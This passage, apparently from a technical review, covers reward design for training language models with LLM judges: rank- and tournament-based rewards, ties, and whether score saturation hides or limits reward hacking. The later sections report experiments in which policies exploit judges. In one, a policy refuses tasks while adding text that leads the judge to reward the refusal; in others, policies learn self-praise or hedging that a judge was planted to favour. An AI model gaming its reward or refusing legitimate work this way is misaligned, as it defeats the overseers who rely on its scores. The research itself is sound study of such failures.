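| ODRPO, rated 7 | +2.31 | 0 | −2.31 |
| ODRPO, rated 1 | +5.77 | +3.46 | −12.70 |

Under GRPO, the misjudged score inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the gap between the 9 and the 8s from 1.41 to 0.31. Under ODRPO, that gap is 2.31 with or without the mistake. But the misjudged answer fails seven thresholds that the others pass, so its penalty grows 5.5-fold.

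Optional weights on the thresholds reduce this problem. One scheme gives more weight to thresholds that about half the group passes, and a second also reduces the weight of thresholds below the group's median rating. With the second scheme, the penalty in the example grows 2.2-fold instead of 5.5-fold.

ODRPO also restores information about the size of score gaps, which per-group scaling removes. If a group has seven 10s and one 9, only the last threshold separates the answers, and the unweighted advantages are the same as in GRPO. If the lowest score is 1 instead of 9, nine thresholds separate that answer from the rest, so its penalty is nine times as large.

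But dividing by the standard deviation at each threshold puts extra weight on thresholds that the policy nearly always passes. Patel and colleagues derive the objective that unweighted ODRPO maximises for large groups:

$$J = \frac{2}{\pi}\sum_k \arcsin\sqrt{P_k}$$

$P_k$ is the probability of a rating of at least $k$, and the full objective averages $J$ over prompts. Raising the chance of a 10 from 98% to 99% increases $J$ about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. The weights that favour evenly split thresholds counteract this.

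The table gives average scores on three benchmarks for factual grounding, general helpfulness and following instructions. MaxRL is similar to GRPO but divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. ODRPO can divide by either one at each threshold. The ODRPO results use the second weighting scheme.

| Policy | GRPO | ODRPO, GRPO division | MaxRL | ODRPO, MaxRL division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
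| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.2 | 44.9 | 43.8 | 45.2 |

ODRPO improved all four averages, but by only 0.7 to 1.5 points, and the results table does not report the spread between runs. The headline 14.8% gain on factual grounding is relative to MaxRL, whose score rose from 14.2 to 16.3, still below plain GRPO's 19.0. The weights did not matter much, since the unweighted version averaged 47.8 for the larger policy. Patel and colleagues also normalise the summed advantages over the whole batch, which could account for part of the gain if plain GRPO ran without that step.

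They also tried having the judge rate each answer up to 32 times and using the most common rating as the reward. With this method, MaxRL's best win rate against the untrained policy was 54.6%, with 16 ratings per answer, whereas ODRPO reached 57.2% with one. This result does not settle whether repeated ratings are worth the extra judge calls, because the most common rating discards information that an average would keep. In the earlier "Circuit" example, the most common rating would almost always be 10, while the average would be about 9.

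## Open-ended agents: comparing answers instead of rating them

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a family of agents with up to 35 billion parameters. Like DR Tulu, these agents search the web and write reports with citations. Xie and colleagues tried two reward schemes that failed before settling on a third.

### Three ways to score a report

In the first scheme, the judge marked each rubric criterion as not satisfied, partially satisfied or satisfied, worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The score was close to 1 in about half the cases, which made it hard to tell good reports from poor ones. Xie and colleagues suspect the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare the report with.

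The second scheme compared the agent's report with one that a teacher model wrote for the same task, and gave the agent 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Early in training the agent lost nearly every time, so its scores collapsed towards zero. A three-point scale can therefore saturate at either end, and comparing reports does not prevent this when the opponent is far stronger than the policy.

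The third scheme keeps the comparison but grades it. The judge reads the agent's report and a reference report together and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The software combines these into weighted totals between 0 and 1 and computes the agent's share:

$$\text{share} = \frac{J_{\text{agent}}}{J_{\text{agent}} + J_{\text{ref}}}$$

A share above 0.5 means the agent's report is better than the reference. For reinforcement learning, the software rounds the share to one of five reward levels. The table compares four reports with a reference that scores 0.80.

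| Agent's total | Share | Win/tie/lose score | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.487 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.467 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.62 | 0.437 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.407 | 0 | 0 |

All four reports lose, but they now get four different rewards. The rounding discards some detail to make the reward less sensitive to small fluctuations in the judge's scores. It also lets the reward saturate again, because every report at least as good as the reference gets a 1. A separate citation check, which accounts for up to a quarter of the reward, can break these ties. If two reports both reach the top level, and sources support 90% of the checked citations in one and 60% in the other, their final rewards are 0.975 and 0.90.

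Xie and colleagues describe the first two schemes as failed early attempts, not as part of a controlled experiment, so it is unclear how much the third scheme improved the final agent.

### Noise among similar answers

A developer can compare the answers in a rollout group with one another instead of with a fixed opponent's. Answers from the same group are usually closer in quality to each other than to the opponent's, and they can't all lose. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on such comparisons when training agents to plan trips, research questions and write long texts.

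Zhang and colleagues argue that pointwise ratings can become unreliable even when no scores are exactly tied. As the policy improves, its answers to a prompt become more alike, and the judge rates them all within a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. But the judge may still favour longer answers or give the same answer a different score on a second reading. Eventually this noise outweighs the real differences between answers, and per-group scaling turns it into full-sized advantages. They call this "discriminative collapse".

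To illustrate the problem, the answers to one query during training were each rated once and then rated repeatedly. Repeated ratings of the same answer varied about as much as the ratings of different answers did in a single round.

The spread of ratings in a single round already includes the noise, which leaves little room for real differences between answers. For example, if a group's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.05 and repeated ratings of one answer have a standard deviation of 0.04, the real differences have a standard deviation of only 0.03, because variances add. The real differences then account for 36% of the variance in the group's ratings.

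This measurement covers one query and only pointwise ratings, so it doesn't show how common the problem is or whether comparisons of the same answers would be less noisy. Averaging four independent ratings per answer would also reduce the noise in the example to 0.02, and real differences would then account for 69% of the variance.

### Five tournament designs

ArenaRL's judge reads the request, a rubric and two trajectories, which are records of the agent's reasoning, tool use and final answer. It scores each trajectory, then swaps their order and scores them again. Adding the two sets of scores cancels any bias toward the trajectory that comes first.

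Comparing every pair in a large group takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues tested four designs that need less against a full round robin. The table gives the number of comparisons for a group of eight and the trained agent's win rate against baseline answers on Open-Travel, a set of 250 trip-planning tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the win rate was 16.4%.

| Design | How it works | Comparisons | Win rate |
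|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | Every answer meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | Anchor comparisons set the seeds, then a knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | Random draw, out after two losses | 14 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | Three rounds between answers with equal records | 12 | 28.3% |
| Anchor | Every answer meets one reference answer | 7 | 27.8% |

The policy writes the anchor answer by always choosing the most probable next token. Comparing the other seven answers with the anchor gives a rough order, but can't reliably separate two that beat it by similar margins. The seeded design uses this order to set up a knockout. The first seed meets the eighth, the second meets the seventh, and so on, so the two likely best answers can't meet in the first round. Answers that reach later rounds rank higher, and accumulated scores decide the order among those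 eliminated in the same round.

The ranks, counted from 0 for the best answer, then become rewards:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

After per-group scaling, the advantages in a group of eight are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout estimates advantages almost as accurately as a round robin. They infer this from the similar performance of the trained agents, which tests the rankings indirectly. With 250 tasks, a win rate near one third has a standard error of about three points, so the order of the five designs is uncertain.

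### ArenaRL against pointwise rewards

For the main comparison on travel and writing tasks, Zhang and colleagues increased the group size to 16, which raised ArenaRL's win rate on Open-Travel from 32.5% to 41.8%. They used Qwen3-8B as the policy and compared ArenaRL with two pointwise baselines, GRPO and GSPO. GSPO is related to GRPO but applies clipping to whole answers instead of individual tokens.

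| Training | Travel, win rate | Research, tasks with a valid report | Research, win rate of valid reports | Writing, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 16.4% | 32% | 16.7% | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 16.4% | 17% | 25.2% | 73.6 |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 21% | 25.2% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 99% | 64.3% | 80.3 |

Noisy ratings of similar answers are unlikely to explain all of these large gains. Something else probably went wrong in the baseline runs. On the research tasks, the GRPO agent usually produced no valid report, often because it ran out of context (the amount of text a model can process at once). A judge should easily rate a missing report below a finished one, yet training with GRPO reduced the share of valid reports from 32% to 17%. With invalid reports counted as losses, the GRPO agent won about 4 of the 100 research tasks, compared with 5 before reinforcement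 learning and 64 with ArenaRL.

ArenaRL's judge also saw the reasoning and tool calls, while the pointwise judge saw only the final answer. A judge that sees the whole trajectory can reward efficient searching directly, whether or not it compares two trajectories.

ArenaRL also used more judge calls than the pointwise baseline. For 16 answers, a seeded knockout takes 30 comparisons, or 60 judge calls because each pair is judged in both orders. With 60 calls, the baseline could have averaged almost four ratings per answer, which would have reduced its noise.

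Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two evaluators on the travel and research tasks. The gains are unlikely to come only from its preferences, because the other evaluator was Claude-4-Sonnet and human verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 73.9% of the time.

### Repeated tournaments with random draws

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs repeated tournaments instead of using seeding. It shuffles the same eight reports into new pairs for each tournament, and a judge picks one winner from each pair. The winners advance until one is left, and every win earns a point. The software then adds up each report's points across the tournaments.

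After one tournament, the winner has three points, the other finalist has two, the losing semifinalists have one each and the other four reports have none. Their advantages are +2.02, +1.07, +0.12 and −0.83. Unlike ArenaRL, this design leaves ties among the early losers. The two best reports also have a one-in-seven chance of meeting in the first round, and if they do, the second best gets the same reward as the worst. Repeating the tournament reduces the effect of an unlucky draw.

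The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, learned from judgments by a 72-billion-parameter model. The table gives the policy's scores on a deep-research benchmark. All the tournaments use the paired format described above.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Score, first epoch | Score, second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall rating | 8 | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, separate rubric scores | – | 42.8 | 41.2 |
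| GDPO, separate rubric scores | – | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One tournament | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

GDPO rates each answer separately but standardises the scores for each criterion before adding them. It learned more slowly at first than the method that compares all pairs, but caught up after two epochs. The way plain GRPO combined the rubric scores may therefore have been a larger problem than the lack of comparison.

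The highest score after the second epoch, 55.1, came from repeating the tournament eight times, with the judge picking two winners from each group of four. That is 4.38 points above GDPO, the strongest baseline. Yang and colleagues report this lead as 4.52 points, but that figure is the lead over comparing all pairs. They tested ten tournament settings, most or all with a single run each, and repeating the tournament more times sometimes lowered the score by five points or more. Random variation could therefore account for part of the lead. The judge used in training also scored the finished policies.

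Although the tournament reduced the number of calls to seven per prompt, the run took 59.7 hours, compared with an average of 11.5 hours for the pointwise methods. Each call has to process two long reports, and later rounds can't start until earlier ones finish.

### Ranks from ratings

Ranking can also change training without any new comparisons. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) introduce RLRR, one version of which uses the same rank formula as ArenaRL. With each of two reward models that score answers separately, they trained a small writing model once on the scores and once on ranks derived from them. Training on ranks instead of scores raised the result on a writing benchmark from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other.

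These modest gains come from fixing the gaps between rewards, since the ranks add no information to the scores. Like any other rescaling, converting scores to ranks can't separate tied scores.

A model that reads four answers together and ranks them did much better, reaching 81.3. But its training data also differed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from comparing answers.

### Do judges compare better than they score?

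In the translation study, joint scoring ordered translations much more accurately than separate scoring. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) tested the same idea on LunarLander, a simple simulation with a known reward in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Yu collected 2,046 short text descriptions of how flights continued from a given moment. Two Gemini models scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked whole groups with ties allowed, and compared descriptions two at a time. The table shows how often each method agreed with the simulation's reward. A tie counts as half, so guessing would give 50%.

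| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing two | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Ranking beat scoring by 7.2 points for the smaller judge (95% interval 5.5 to 9.0) and 10.5 for the larger one (8.5 to 12.5). Comparing two descriptions also beat scoring, by 8.2 points (5.3 to 11.2) and 9.9 (6.2 to 13.6). The larger judge gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, which explains many of its ties. Ties explain only part of the gap, however. Without them, scoring would have been right on about 63% of the remaining pairs for the smaller judge and 61% for the larger one, still below ranking's accuracy on all pairs.

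Ranking a group in one call was about as accurate as comparing two descriptions at a time, so a single ranking could replace a tournament for short answers. But eight research reports might be too long to compare in one prompt.

Comparison was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring when outcomes differed clearly, but all three methods were close to chance near ties. ArenaRL recommends comparison because answers become similar, so this result is a problem for its argument. The result suggests that comparison recovers clear differences that tied scores hide, but helps little when the answers are almost equal.

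The task is very different from report writing, and the known reward was an imperfect standard. The judges were told that the craft should come to rest on the pad. In many flights it was standing still when time ran out, but it received no landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. Some of the judges' apparent errors were therefore reasonable readings of the instructions.

Near ties can cause training to fail. In one experiment, Yu added a requirement to land on the left half of the pad and used the smaller judge's rankings as the only reward. Before training, the judge had preferred the left landing in 98% of test pairs, but every flight in the first five runs crashed. This happened because early training consisted almost entirely of crashes and the descriptions left out the speeds needed to tell a near-landing from a violent impact.

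With better descriptions, 99% of the flights that didn't crash ended on the left, but only 27% of all flights landed. With error-free comparisons, 92% landed. The judge was right on only 53% of pairs of nearly equal crashes, so it gave the policy little help in moving from bad crashes to less bad ones.

### Ranking answers that are equally good

ArenaRL ranks eight travel plans even if they are equally good, and gives them advantages from +1.53 to −1.53, as if they differed greatly. When two answers get equal scores, the published algorithm advances the second one in the pair, which in the first round is the one with the lower seed.

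A ranking also discards absolute quality, so the best answer in a bad group is still rewarded, as with the joint ratings of translations. In ArenaRL, the best of eight plans always gets +1.53, whether the plans are poor or excellent. ArenaRL's average reward is 0.5 in every group, so a developer can't use it to see whether the policy is improving. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their tournament rewards and rely on a separate benchmark.

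Ranking also discards the size of a failure. Yu compares an option that always earns 0 with one that earns 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The second wins 90% of the comparisons, so ranking favours it, although its average reward is −1.1. A trip planner could learn to prefer a slightly nicer itinerary that occasionally leaves the traveller stranded. GRPO with per-group scaling also chose the worse option in all 20 of Yu's test runs, whereas unscaled rewards led to the better one. Replacing ranks with ordinary ratings is therefore not enough to fix the problem.

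### Allowing ties and keeping a floor

One response is to let the judge declare a tie. In Yu's method, each comparison gives an answer +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The answer's advantage is the average of these scores, before scaling across the batch. If eight answers all tie, each gets zero. If one loses to the other seven, and those seven tie with each other, the loser gets −1 and each of the others gets +0.14.

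Allowing ties helps only if the judge uses them. Yu's larger judge could give ties in its rankings but did so for just 2.7% of pairs, even though it was close to guessing on the closest pairs. A developer could also count a pair as tied when swapping the order of the answers changes the judge's preference.

Another reply is that random mistakes between nearly equal answers do little lasting harm. Yu proves that such errors do not change the direction of the average update as long as the judge is right more often than wrong. In a simulation where about 25% of comparisons had the wrong result, LunarLander's final return fell from 262 to 70 when the errors were spread randomly across all pairs, but only to 258 when they were concentrated near ties. The proof does not cover a judge that consistently prefers the longer of two equally good answers. A forced ranking would turn that preference into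 a reward for length.

Ranking answers against each other loses information about their absolute quality. For tasks such as maths, where a program can check the answer, Niu and colleagues limit this loss by ranking every correct answer above every wrong one. They also prevent a correct answer's advantage from falling below −0.001 and a wrong answer's from rising above +0.001. Without the first limit, if all eight answers were correct, the last-ranked one would get −1.58 under the version of RLRR that adds a small ranking bonus to the correctness score. When Niu and colleagues stopped putting correct answers first, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks fell from 47.1% to 45.7%.

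Open-ended tasks rarely have such a check. Tournament-GRPO adds a point for following the required format, but this point doesn't measure the report's quality. QUEST sets a more useful floor by giving an agent's report no reward if its total is below about 74% of the reference report's. The best of eight bad reports then earns nothing, but if every report in a group falls below the floor, the group again provides no training signal.

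## Whether saturation hides, invites or limits exploitation

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the judge about that prompt. Saturation could hide reward exploitation from the developer, invite it by rewarding easily produced features as much as good work, or limit it by ending the judge's influence.

### A flat reward curve

Saturation may hide exploitation because a score can't rise above the top of its scale. If the policy has learned to get the top score with bad answers, the average reward stays flat whether the answers improve or get worse. The developer can then tell the difference only with a measure that training doesn't use.

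In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold" judge whose ratings from 0 to 9 stood in for true quality. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate these ratings. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others first imitated the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using the expected score as the reward.

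With the judges that didn't reason, most policies reached the maximum reward of 9. By the end of training, all of them showed severe exploitation, with high scores from the training judge and falling scores from the gold judge. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented it.

With the reasoning judges, rewards also rose almost to 9, but so did the gold judge's scores. The scores did not reveal a problem that Liu and colleagues found by reading 100 answers from one of the policies. The policy consistently declined the task and added text that led the judge to treat refusal as the right response. The same policy won 89.6% of its creative-writing comparisons on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

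A second model is therefore not always an independent measure. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning, so what fooled them was likely to fool it too. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without this imitation, the gold judge's scores did not stay high. Agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers did little to predict this difference. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained without the imitation scored 86.0 out of 100 for agreement, and a 4-billion-parameter judge trained with it scored 85.9.

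*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* checks its training judge against the unanimous verdicts of three models from different companies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family. It tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met, and the gap between the two judges' scores. A constant bias in either judge can't make their scores diverge over training.

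Both methods keep the same rubric, so they can miss flaws in the rubric itself. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, describes this problem in medical training. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. The share showed no such trend with a strong judge, but judges that didn't see the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

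The main objection is that a rising reward can hide exploitation just as well as a saturated one. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge marked maths answers, and its scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. A rising curve may be more misleading than a flat one because it looks like progress.

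Saturation can remove other warning signs, however. In the maths runs, the gradient grew when exploitation began. If every group were uniform, the reward would produce no gradient, so this sign would disappear too.

### What a tie at the top teaches

Saturation may invite exploitation before every answer gets full marks. If the judge can't distinguish excellent answers from good ones, both get the top score and the same advantage. If an easily produced feature also earns the top score, training reinforces it as strongly as real quality.

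Suppose a group of responses is rated 10, 10, 6 and 6. One of the 10s is an excellent explanation, and the other is a mediocre one that confidently claims to cover everything. Both 10s get an advantage of +1. If the policy can produce the confident tone more easily than a better explanation, the tone may spread faster.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how policies find such features. Their setup, CHERRL, adds a known bias to a judge's rubric score:

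$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for itself, and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on $r$, while $r_{\text{clean}}$ serves as the measure of quality. In six of eight runs, $r$ kept rising while $r_{\text{clean}}$ levelled off or fell. In the two others, the policy did not find the feature, perhaps because it was rare in that kind of answer.

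Exploitation began earlier when the feature was more common in successful answers at the start. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, where 1 means equally common in both.

| Training data | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
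| Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | 1.02 | 68 |

The policy trained to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 42.8 before training.

These runs show that features accompanying success can spread, but they don't show that saturation causes this. CHERRL adds the bonus on top of the clean score, so even an answer with full marks can gain another half point. With a saturated judge, however, an answer that already has full marks gains nothing from the feature.

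### Errors among the best answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why errors at the top of the scale matter most. The paper is about over-optimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

The theory starts from a known result about training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

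where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Zhang and colleagues measure an answer's true quality by the share of the starting policy's answers that it beats, so quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. They assume that the judge's scores are spread in the same way but may be in the wrong order. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with the score $u$, the trained policy's average quality is

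$$Q = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of the scores gets 63% of the weight in this average, and the bottom half gets less than 1%. A judge can therefore misorder most of the poor answers with little harm. In the paper's calculations, a judge that ranks only the best 10% correctly still comes close to the best possible result once the policy has moved a moderate distance from its start. Errors in ranking the best answers can go unnoticed while the policy stays close to its start, but the win rate collapses as the policy moves further away.

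This theorem does not cover saturation, because it assumes scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, which rules out ties. But its formula for the best policy can still be applied to a judge that gives the entire top half one score. The table compares this judge with one that ranks everything correctly and one that reverses the order of the top half. It lists the trained policy's average true quality, which is 0.50 before training.

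| Judge's treatment of the top half | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All tied | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Reversed order | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point. As it does, quality eventually falls back to its starting level with the reversed order, but keeps rising towards 0.75, the average quality of the top half, with ties. In this model, saturation limits improvement but does not make answers worse.

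However, the model gives equal scores to answers of equal quality, so it leaves out features that raise an answer's score without improving it. If a mediocre answer with confident wording gets a 10 more reliably than an excellent answer without it, the policy will move towards the mediocre answer, and quality will decline because of the difference in reliability rather than because the two answers can tie at 10.

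### Rubrics refined on strong answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better distinctions among strong answers improve training. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared two strong answers and added or revised criteria to capture differences in their quality. In the repeated version, the current rubric scored a pool of answers, and GPT-4.1 compared the top two again.

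In a medical example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The new criterion required the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did.

The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, trained with GRPO, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria. The "good" answers used to refine the rubrics came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse version used answers from a larger group of strong models. The middle columns show the trained policy's win rate against the stronger Qwen3-8B. The last column shows how often the rubric's preference matched GPT-4.1's on pairs of high-quality answers, with ties counted as wrong.

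| Rubric | General | Health | Finance | Agreement on strong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

Each refinement improved the win rate in all three domains. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so the win rates could reflect its preferences. But the HealthBench score, which relies on criteria from experts, also rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

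In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Repeatedly refining the rubrics on diverse answers greatly delayed this over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

The results are stronger evidence for the advice to refine rubrics on strong answers than for the claim about saturation. The 40.3% agreement figure counts ties as errors, so it doesn't show that the rubric did worse than guessing. A rubric that tied on 30% of the pairs and ordered 58% of the rest correctly would get about the same result. Without the tie rate, we can't tell whether refinement broke ties or corrected reversals, and the calculation above suggests that only reversals would cause a decline.

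The experiment also had no version with four good pairs, so part of the gain from four great pairs may come from repeated revision rather than the quality of the answers. Agreement on low-quality pairs also rose, from 66.2% to 69.8% with the most refined rubrics.

### Rewards flattened on purpose

The opposite argument is that the score ceiling limits exploitation, because once every response in a group has the top score, the reward no longer pushes the policy to exploit the judge's flaws further on that prompt. Some methods deliberately flatten high rewards for this reason.

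Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a reference reward that counts as good enough for each prompt. The policy trains on

$$u = \ln \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that the answer beats the reference. Well below the reference, $u$ rises almost as fast as $r$. Above it, $u$ flattens out and approaches 0.

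Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Their raw rewards are $\ln 99 = 4.60$ and $\ln 999 = 6.91$. With $\beta = 1$, training on the raw rewards multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed rewards multiplies it by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. The raw rewards therefore strongly favor the second answer because of a difference that the reward model probably can't measure reliably.

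The transformation also prevents a high score on one quality from making up for failure on another. For example, one answer might have a 90% chance of being helpful enough and a 90% chance of being harmless enough, while another has chances of 99% and 45%. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but the transformed rewards favour the first by a factor of 1.8.

In PPO experiments, the transformed rewards led to higher win rates at the same distance from the starting policy. Separate evaluators, including a larger reward model not used in training, judged the results.

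Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend bounded rewards that rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, PAR, uses $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ without the logarithm. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared several ways of changing the reward. The table gives each policy's length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0.

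| Reward | Win rate after one epoch |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled with the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid method did far better than the raw reward, but its win rate ended slightly below the starting model's 50%. In this setup, it did not stop the reward and the win rate from diverging. One possible reason is that it limits high rewards but not very low ones. Clipping also failed, perhaps because its limits rise with the average reward. Rescaling worked well without flattening high rewards, so the benefit may come from keeping rewards in a fixed range rather than from saturation.

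In a simpler test that more closely resembles a saturated judge, Fu and colleagues replaced every reward above 5 with 5, and a lower ceiling reduced exploitation. They also found that the win rate was still high around the time the PAR reward levelled off, and they suggest using this plateau as a signal to stop training. But another reward-shaping function, which rose slowly at first and then levelled off abruptly, led to exploitation later in training.

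### The difference between a soft and a hard ceiling

PAR helped less under GRPO than under PPO. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's second network, which has trouble predicting very large rewards and which GRPO lacks. GRPO's per-group scaling may be another reason.

| Reward | Advantages without scaling | Advantages with per-group scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | ±0.25 | ±1 |
| Sigmoid | ±0.0035 | ±1 |
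| Hard ceiling at 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

The sigmoid nearly removes the difference, but per-group scaling restores it. Only the hard ceiling removes it with or without scaling. A judge's whole-number scores have a hard ceiling, but its expected scores have a soft one, because 8.99 and 8.97 can still produce full-sized advantages. This could be one reason exploitation was so severe in Liu and colleagues' experiments even though most policies reached the maximum.

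*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same danger in image generation, where the amplified score gaps led the policy to learn features that raised its reward without improving the images. With one reward model, scores kept rising while image quality collapsed around step 160. Exploitation began earlier with the reward model whose scores had the smaller spread within groups.

### Pass/fail against continuous rewards

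If ceilings limit exploitation, a pass/fail reward might too, because all passing answers score the same. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tests this on factual errors. Its judge compares the whole answer with documents from the web and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. VeriScore, the continuous alternative, splits the answer into claims and checks each one.

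After training with the pass/fail reward, 45.8% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers were wrong, compared with 51.7% after training with the continuous reward. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4% with the pass/fail reward and by 22.8% with the continuous one. Chen and colleagues argue that a pass/fail reward is harder to exploit because it gives no partial credit for changes in style.

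The two rewards also used different checking methods, so the scale may not explain the difference. A KL penalty and early stopping helped protect the model's other skills too. More importantly, this reward is strict, because a single contradiction loses the whole point, whereas a saturated judge gives full marks too easily. The experiment therefore supports a strict cut-off but not a generous one.

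In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the same reward models and merged scores that were too close to distinguish reliably. One prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, when several people won titles in different events. A well-known reward model gave correct names scores from −1.3 to −19.3, and gave one wrong name −18.8. Most of these differences had nothing to do with correctness, but a policy could still learn from them.

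One method scores each answer four more times while randomly switching off small parts of the reward model. It uses the variation in scores to estimate which answers might be equally good, groups them, and gives each group a whole-number reward. If all the answers to a prompt fall into one group, they all receive the same reward and produce no update.

Viswanathan and colleagues then planted a preference for hedging words such as "possibly" in 10% or 20% of a reward model's training pairs. At 20%, the policy trained on raw rewards hedged excessively and did worse at its task. Grouped rewards reduced the hedging and preserved task performance. Clipping the rewards, which flattens the extremes, worked well at 10% but failed badly at 20%.

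In a further test with four existing reward models, grouped rewards were better in 10 of 24 comparisons, and Viswanathan and colleagues found no significant losses in the other 14. But in one of those 14, on maths problems, a reward model's average fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with grouping because one of the three runs failed. This large drop did not count as significant because the runs varied so much. All the tests used the same base model.

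This is the best evidence that ties can protect a policy, but these ties depend on the reward model's uncertainty about a particular pair. A saturated judge instead ties answers because they have reached the top of the scale, even if it could distinguish them.

### Why a ceiling may come too late

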